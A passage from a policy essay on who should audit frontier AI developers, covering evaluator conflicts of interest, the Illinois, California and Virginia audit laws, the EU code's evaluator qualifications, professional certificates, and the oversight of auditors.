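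Standard terms would help METR most if several evaluators insisted on them together. If only one non-profit demands editorial control, an AI company may replace it with one that doesn't.

### A campaign group that grades companies

The Future of Life Institute takes positions on some of the matters it grades. One of its 37 indicators is whether a company has endorsed the Superintelligence Statement of October 2025, which the institute organised. The statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is a broad scientific consensus that it would be safe and controllable. A company that opposes the ban can therefore lose marks for disagreeing with the institute.

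The institute says in its defence that outside reviewers do all the scoring, and that it chooses them for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest. This is a real safeguard, since the institute's staff can't lower a company's grade for lobbying against them, and a reviewer who thinks the indicator is unfair can ignore it. But the institute still chooses the indicators, the evidence and the reviewers. Some reviewers are campaigners too, including Encode's Sneha Revanur, and David Krueger, who initiated a well-known public statement on the risk of extinction from AI. They may have strong views about what companies ought to do even if they have no financial conflict.

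These commitments seem to affect companies' letter grades more than their ranking. Moving a company from the lowest grade to the highest on the Superintelligence Statement would change its overall score by only 0.07, if reviewers weight the ten indicators in its domain equally. Existential safety, the institute's main concern, matters much more because it makes up a sixth of the score. Leaving it out would raise Anthropic's score from 2.66 to about 2.9, and its grade from C+ to B-. But judging by the published grades, no companies would change places, except possibly Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, which are practically tied. A reader who doesn't share the institute's worries can still use most of its ranking, but has reason to be wary of the claim that every company deserves a C+ or worse.

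Another difference between a cause and a fee is that evaluators usually advertise their causes. The institute is open about its worries about superintelligence, so readers can allow for them. A strong opinion may also be the result of studying the evidence, and excluding everyone who has concluded that AI companies are reckless, or everyone who has concluded that they are careful, would bias a panel. The safeguards that Brundage and colleagues propose deal mainly with financial and professional ties. To address causes, an organiser could invite reviewers who disagree about the danger, and publish the results with and without the contested indicators.

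### Whether competence and independence conflict

Many people think that AI assessment has to sacrifice some independence, at least for now, to get competent evaluators. They argue that only people with recent experience at frontier developers understand the technology well enough, that most of these people have shares, friends or job prospects in the industry, and that nobody can train replacements quickly. Brundage and colleagues accept part of this argument, noting that many frontier AI experts own shares in frontier companies and that excluding them all could leave too few auditors.

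Some audit work needs recent technical experience, such as judging whether a test has brought out everything a model can do. The lawyer who discovered that Larkfield's chief executive could dismiss the safety committee did not need it, and neither did the auditor who compared approval dates with launch dates. An organiser can therefore apply strict rules to the parts of an audit that are unaffected by the shortage of people with that experience.

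The ties also vary in size. Someone with $200,000 in a fund that has 4% of its money in an AI company has $8,000 at stake, and loses $800 if the company's share price falls by 10%. A former employee with $2 million of the company's shares loses $200,000 from the same fall. A rule that treated both as shareholders would exclude almost everyone with a pension. Brundage and colleagues distinguish direct holdings from indirect ones for this reason.

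An evaluator with ties to one AI company doesn't necessarily have ties to another. A former OpenAI engineer might have no friends at Google DeepMind when she audits it, but she may still own OpenAI shares, which could gain value if a competitor got a bad report. Experts from competing companies therefore have conflicts of interest too, but some of these could bias them against the company they assess rather than in its favor.

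There are probably only a few hundred full-time specialists, and training replacements to be experts in machine learning or biology takes years. Better terms may attract people who already have the skills. In Gujarat, when Duflo and colleagues offered auditors a fee that covered the cost of the work, more firms volunteered than the researchers could use. Those firms were already certified, so this shows only that existing auditors preferred the new system, but it is still encouraging. The auditors also became much more truthful without any change in their qualifications. Their old reports had been wrong because of how plants hired and paid them, so requiring better degrees would not have addressed the cause.

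The conflict is therefore exaggerated except for a few specialised judgements. When an audit needs an expert with ties to an AI company, the organiser can ask her to establish facts and leave the verdict to a lead auditor who has no such ties. The lead auditor still has to understand the expert's findings, and a second expert with opposite interests would help the auditor check them. If a former Larkfield engineer and a competitor's engineer both find that Larkfield tested the wrong version of its model, their shares are unlikely to be the reason they agree.

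## Credentials and legal qualifications for AI auditors

In 2026, American states began making rules about who may audit AI developers. Illinois made outside audits compulsory, California created a register of auditors and a separate scheme for recognising expert auditors, and Virginia ordered a study. The rules are more specific about an auditor's ties to a company than about what the auditor must know.

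### The Illinois audit

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) on 6 July 2026. Its audit rule applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had over $500 million in revenue the year before, including affiliates' revenue. From January 2028, each must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and hire an independent auditor every year. California and New York had already regulated such developers, but without requiring an annual audit (Levi, Ridgway et al., 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*).

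The auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied with the act's rules on frameworks and describe any material deviations. The auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls, including how it appoints and empowers the senior staff responsible. At Larkfield, an auditor would therefore have reason to ask what the safety committee has the power to stop.

The same part of the act forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If Larkfield announces that its model can't help anyone build a biological weapon, the auditor may need to know whether that is true, and can't find out from company records alone.

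The act requires auditors to have "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in frontier model safety. It doesn't mention a degree, exam or licence. The act refers to the firm's experience of employing experts, so a law firm that once hired two former AI lab engineers as contractors might qualify more easily than a firm founded last month by ten such engineers.

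Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay the auditor, but the payment can't depend on the result. The audit provisions don't include a waiting period for former employees or a limit on how many years a developer may keep the same auditor. Larkfield would still choose its own auditor, as the polluting plants in Gujarat did before the experiment there.

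The lead auditor must sign the report, which must list the participants, their conflicts of interest, the methods and the kind of information they examined. This is a big improvement on the reports that Staufer and colleagues studied, which disclosed almost nothing about who chose and paid the evaluators. But the report doesn't have to include the participants' qualifications, so readers may not learn whether any of the auditors is, for example, a biologist.

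Auditors can see all the material they reasonably need, including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer may make them read it on its premises and forbid them to take notes or keep copies. These precautions protect secrets, but they would make it hard for a second auditor to check the first one's work. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It makes the redactions itself, within the act's limits.

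### California's two laws and Virginia's study

Two California laws became law on 9 September 2026, although their main duties start later. *AB 1405* (CalMatters, 2026) creates a register of AI auditors. Under *SB 813* (GovBuddy, 2026), the state will designate some auditors as "independent verification organizations". The table compares both with the Illinois act.

| | Illinois SB 315 | California AB 1405 | California SB 813 |
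|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Audits from January 2028 | Compulsory registration from January 2029 | Criteria due by January 2028 |
| Duty on developers | Hire an auditor every year | None | None |
| Expertise | Demonstrated competence, including experience of hiring frontier safety experts | The team must together have the knowledge and skills the audit needs | The state must consider whether staff have sufficient technical expertise |
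| Independence | No financial interest in either direction | No interest or relationship likely to impair judgment; no auditing of one's own work | No operational dependence on the assessed company or control by it |
| Losing approved status | No register or designation to lose | The state may remove an auditor from the register | The state must write procedures for suspending or ending a designation |

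AB 1405 covers audits of the internal controls, processes or systems that an AI system needs to comply with state law. An auditor registers by submitting contact details, any certifications, a description of up to 500 words and a standard operating procedure. The state doesn't have to examine applicants, and it must announce that registration isn't an endorsement. Auditors must still display their registration number in all their advertising, and customers could easily mistake it for a licence.

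The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* loosely describes California's two laws as creating a state licensing process. The coalition testified at hearings on both bills and wants more outside auditing, so it has reason to overstate their significance.

The rules on independence are more demanding. The engineer who left Larkfield six months ago, after helping to design its release procedure, couldn't audit that procedure for her new firm until 12 months after she left. The firm could assign her to audit a subject in which she had no material role, unless another tie, such as her Larkfield shares, would impair her judgment. Auditors also can't look for a job with a company while they are auditing it.

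Licensed accountants who follow their profession's own rules on competence and independence count as meeting the law's standards for both. The state's Board of Accountancy, rather than the agency that runs the register, investigates complaints against them. The board has experience disciplining professionals, but it may need outside help to judge whether an accountant misunderstood a test for cyberattacks.

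SB 813 could provide stronger evidence of auditors' expertise, because the state will have to assess applicants against published criteria. The criteria don't exist yet. The Government Operations Agency must consult working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The engineers know which tests are informative, but they would also help decide who may audit their employers.

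Developers don't have to use a designated organisation. They may want to, though, because a court hearing a claim that an AI system caused harm can treat an audit under the law's standards as relevant but not conclusive evidence.

Virginia has gone less far. The bill introduced there would have let verification organisations apply for a state licence, according to VPAP's *HB797* (2026). The version that passed, the Virginia General Assembly's *An Act to direct the Joint Commission on Technology and Science* (2026), only orders the commission to study whether a framework for such organisations is feasible. It has to consider licensing only if it recommends a framework, and its report was due on 1 November 2026. The Virginia General Assembly's *Evaluate Framework for Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) provides $25,000 for the work, a twelfth of the lowest price that Brundage and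 colleagues estimate for a single audit lasting a few weeks.

The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) names Fathom, a group that promotes verification organisations, as the source of California's bill. Fathom (2026) welcomed Virginia's law as the first to advance the group's model.

### External evaluators under the EU's code

The European Union has written more specific qualifications for people who test models, but not for those who audit companies. These qualifications appear in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code that developers of the most advanced models can follow to meet their obligations under the AI Act.

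Evaluation teams must combine technical skill with knowledge of the particular danger. The code gives three indications of either kind of expertise:

- a PhD, recognised publications, or equivalent research or engineering experience relevant to the risk
- having developed a published evaluation method for the risk that is peer-reviewed or widely used
- three years' work in a directly relevant field, or equivalent experience if the field is new

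External evaluators must have significant expertise in the danger they are assessing, experience of testing models, and suitable information security. If they need access to commercial secrets, they must also agree to keep them confidential. An experienced biologist without a doctorate could therefore contribute the knowledge of biological weapons, provided the team also knew how to test a model. An auditor who had spent 20 years examining company records wouldn't qualify on that experience alone.

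A developer can go without external evaluators if its model is no riskier than one already shown to be acceptable, or if it searches for qualified evaluators and can't appoint any. A public call open for 20 business days would count as an adequate search. The developer must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the model's risks are acceptable.

This exemption is realistic in a field with so few specialists, but it relies heavily on the developer's good faith. A company that dislikes outside scrutiny could offer poor terms, receive no suitable applications and proceed without it. The requirement to allow for uncertainty restrains the company only if somebody at the EU's AI Office is prepared to challenge the company's conclusion. Illinois's audit rule has no equivalent exemption, so a developer there that can't find a competent auditor has a legal problem.

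### Whether a legal duty can create a profession

James and Chase Malackowski think Illinois AI developers may struggle to find an auditor. Their column in The Korea Times, *Illinois ordered an audit of AI developers. Who will do it?* (July 2026), describes the audit as the work of "a profession that does not exist". They argue that accounting firms have experience of compliance work and specialist evaluators know the models, but no existing type of firm has both. They add that standards bodies write methods but don't sign audits.

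The Malackowskis co-founded a company that sells AI assurance, so they would benefit if customers and legislators agreed that the field needs new institutions. They also overstate one obstacle when they write that the act forbids auditors to have research relationships with the developers they audit. The act forbids financial interests, so it wouldn't clearly exclude an evaluator with an unpaid research partnership, though the partnership might impair her judgment.

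According to NYU Stern's *Show Your Work* (2026), NetChoice and two other technology trade groups opposed the Illinois bill requiring an audit because certified auditors, auditing methods and agreed safety standards didn't exist. Citizen Portal reports that Laura Bennett of the California Chamber of Commerce made a similar objection to California's AB 1405, telling legislators that a register without clear standards would encourage audits of questionable quality.

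NYU Stern responds that the Illinois requirement will itself encourage people to develop the expertise, and that a 2028 start gives them time. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* puts the available time at roughly a year and a half. A European think tank called interface likewise argued that compulsory outside assessment under the EU's code would expand the supply of assessors and lower the price, which would help small developers that can't employ every kind of specialist themselves.

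The history the Malackowskis recount partly supports this reply, because it includes two cases where people needed checks before a mature profession existed to provide them. In 1894, an insurance investigator opened a laboratory in Chicago, which became Underwriters Laboratories, to test electrical products that were burning down buildings. The securities laws of 1933 and 1934 led to a profession that checks company accounts.

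Fire insurers had a reason to want accurate tests because they paid for the damage. An AI developer that buys an audit only because the law requires it may be content with a cheap one. In Gujarat, compulsory pollution audits created a profession of qualified auditors, many of whom made up their readings.

AI auditors also have few customers. The experts who led the drafting of the EU's code assumed that its strictest obligations would apply to between five and 15 developers. If ten developers each paid $1 million a year for an audit, the $10 million would support about 40 specialists at $250,000 each, before the audit firms paid for anything else. That may be enough for the audits, but training courses, professional bodies and competing audit firms would probably need customers other than the frontier developers.

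NYU Stern also argues that the Illinois audit is modest, because auditors mainly check whether a company has followed its own framework and don't have to decide whether its safeguards are good enough. This makes the shortage of experts less serious, but it also makes the audit less useful when a framework is vague. If Larkfield's framework says that the company "may" consult outside experts, even an excellent auditor can't find the company in breach if it consults nobody.

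### What happened in New York City

New York City had already made audits compulsory when the AI auditing profession hardly existed. Under Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, employers may not use certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has tested them for bias in the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results. These audits assess a product, mostly by comparing how often it selects people of different sexes and races.

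The city's rules define an independent auditor as someone capable of objective and impartial judgment on everything within the audit. They exclude anyone who has helped to use, develop or distribute the tool, and anyone who, during the audit, works for the employer or the vendor or has a significant financial interest in either. The rules don't require a qualification in statistics, employment law or any other subject.

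Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners for *Auditing Work* (2024). They found wide disagreement about who counted as a legitimate auditor, and auditors took on quite different roles. Auditors also struggled to get data from employers and vendors. The researchers concluded that the law had failed to create an effective system, partly because it left auditors and companies to define its key terms.

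In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues describe how student investigators checked the websites of 391 employers and found only 18 audit reports. Some of the other 373 employers may have been following the law. They may not have used a tool that it covers, and employers had a good deal of discretion to decide that theirs fell outside it. Outsiders therefore couldn't tell whether an employer with no public report was breaking the law.

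Illinois avoids some of these problems because its thresholds for computing power and revenue leave less room for argument about who must have an audit, and a missing report from one of a handful of famous companies would be obvious. But like New York, it relies on general language about auditors. If one Illinois auditor spends three months interviewing staff and another spends two weeks reading policies, each may believe she has followed "best practices".

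### What the certificates test

Professional certificates could make such words more definite. Advanced in AI Audit, from ISACA, an association for IT auditors, is the one most clearly designed for auditors. According to ISACA, candidates need an active qualification in auditing or accountancy, experience of IT audit or advisory work, and some technical experience with AI. ISACA's *Six additional global credentials now included among prerequisites* added to the original three accepted qualifications, which were for information systems auditors, internal auditors and American public accountants.

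ISACA's *Advanced in AI Audit Exam Candidate Guide* (2025) describes a two-and-a-half-hour exam with 90 multiple-choice questions. About 41 questions cover the operation of AI systems, 30 cover governance and risk, and 19 cover auditing tools and techniques. The governance part includes privacy, ethics, regulation and the ability to advise an organisation on introducing AI, according to ISACA's *What is covered on the AAIA exam?* Holders renew the certificate every three years through further education, without having to resit the exam, according to O*NET OnLine's *Certification*.

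The other credentials that people often mention alongside it serve different purposes.

| Credential | Who or what it covers | Entry | Main subject | What it leaves untested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISACA's Advanced in AI Audit | Experienced auditors | An existing audit or accountancy qualification, plus relevant experience | Governance, AI operations and audit techniques | Performance on a real audit |
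| ForHumanity's auditor certification | People who audit against ForHumanity's criteria | Open training, then exams | The criteria of particular audit schemes | Expertise in dangers outside those schemes |
| IAPP's AI governance certificate | Staff who manage AI risks, often from law or privacy | No earlier qualification | AI law, risk and governance | The ability to collect and test audit evidence |
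| ISO/IEC 42006 | Organisations that certify AI management systems | Assessment by an accreditation body | Competence and procedures of the certifier | Whether a particular AI model is safe |

ISO/IEC 42006 is a standard for certification bodies, so an individual can't hold it as a credential. A company asks a certification body to examine its management of AI against another standard, ISO/IEC 42001, and an accreditation body checks that the certification body is competent to do this. The resulting certificate is evidence that the company has a working management system, but the company could still have followed that system and decided to accept a terrible risk.

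None of the three personal certificates would establish that someone can judge a test of whether an AI model could help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. A multiple-choice exam can't show whether a candidate would notice a backdated approval or persuade a frightened employee to talk. ISACA's entry requirements at least make it likely that its certificate holders have handled records and evidence.

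The ISACA certificate and the EU's code favour people with almost opposite backgrounds. An accountant who passes ISACA's exam may lack the research experience expected under the code, while a researcher with a PhD and several published tests for dangerous capabilities can't get the certificate without first qualifying as an auditor. An audit of Larkfield needs both people, and a rule that required every team member to have the certificate, or every member to have the research experience, would exclude one of them.

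No published study appears to have tested whether holders of these certificates assess AI companies better than other people do. In the factory audits that Short and colleagues studied, training in a certification scheme's rules made no detectable difference. A certificate may still be a useful minimum requirement, particularly for customers who would otherwise have to take an auditor's word that she knows the subject.

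### Public and private auditors

Governments could also do some of the auditing themselves. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi et al., 2024) examines nine audit regimes in other industries to determine which parts of AI auditing belong with the state. Robert Trager, who co-wrote it, later joined the AI Safety Index's panel.

They recommend that public bodies take a direct part in the most safety-critical model tests, especially those that need access to a model's inner workings, because the dangers are severe, the information is sensitive, and verifying developers' claims is expensive. They think private firms could carry out governance and security audits more efficiently, under public oversight, because other industries have long experience of both. Private firms could also run tests that need only ordinary access to a model.

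This division makes sense at Larkfield. A government biologist with a security clearance can discuss details of a pathogen that a commercial auditor should probably never see. A good private auditor could compare 14 releases with their approval dates, since that requires no state secrets.

Public auditors don't need Larkfield's fee, but they can have other conflicts of interest. A government may want to attract AI companies or buy their models. It also has to recruit people whom developers pay very well. Stein and colleagues estimate that a large jurisdiction such as the United States or the EU might need hundreds of employees for AI audits, as in nuclear safety and the life sciences. Britain's AI Security Institute has a staff at the lower end of that range, though most of its work is testing and research.

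The experts who led the drafting of the EU's code wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people, and the whole team responsible for the AI Act to 200. They warned that if the AI Office recruited in the ordinary way, it would lose the best candidates to places such as the British institute, which used headhunters, higher pay and fast hiring to attract staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The institute's success shows that governments can compete for specialists, but it also means that more public auditors assess companies they used to work for.

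Illinois relies on private auditors and gives the state a fairly small role. Developers send a redacted report to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency, but the General Assembly didn't require either office to repeat any of the auditor's work. Somebody would have to supervise the auditors for the audit to resemble the system that Stein and colleagues recommend.

### Who would oversee the auditors

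Financial auditing offers a model. Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board in 2002, after the collapse of the energy company Enron and its auditor, Arthur Andersen. The board registers firms that audit listed companies, inspects their work and can punish them. *Outsider Oversight* (2022), by Raji, Xu and colleagues, draws on this example to propose an oversight board for AI audits.

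An earlier version of SB 813 would have set up a California AI Standards and Safety Commission. The final law instead gives the work to an existing agency. That agency must decide how to suspend or remove organisations that misrepresent their qualifications, hide conflicts or fall below professional standards. Under AB 1405, members of the public can report misconduct by a registered auditor, and an audit firm may not punish an employee who does so. Complaints will probably expose some auditors who lie about their independence, but are less likely to expose one who never noticed that Larkfield had tested the wrong version of its model, because nobody may know there is anything to report.

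Inspection would work better for that kind of mistake. An AI oversight body could have a second team re-check a random sample of findings, as in Gujarat, but only if the original records were still available. California requires registered auditors to keep the evidence behind their results for at least ten years, whereas an Illinois developer may forbid its auditor to keep copies.

Stricter oversight disadvantages people outside the established professions. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) warned in its *AI Accountability Policy Report* (2024) that credential requirements could narrow participation in auditing. For instance, the journalists who examined a tool for predicting reoffending needed neither a licence nor its maker's consent. A rule that recognised only credentialed auditors might have let the maker dismiss their findings without answering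 them.

AB 1405 may create a small version of this problem. From 2029, no unregistered person may conduct an audit that the law covers, and its definition of a covered audit doesn't mention payment. Suppose a campaign group uses public documents to assess whether Larkfield's internal controls comply with California law, and calls the result an audit. Larkfield might argue that the group needed to register. The state can settle the question by regulation. A clear exemption for journalism, research and campaigning would do little harm to customers, who mainly need protection from firms that sell them bad audits.

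Credentials are easier to justify for the person who signs a compulsory audit than for everyone who contributes to it. Larkfield's lead auditor could need formal recognition that an oversight body can withdraw, while the biologist, the former laboratory engineer and the disability charity that advises her would only need to have relevant knowledge and declare their interests. The oversight body would have to be able to judge all of their work, so it would need to recruit from the same few hundred specialists as the auditors, the government institutes and the AI companies.
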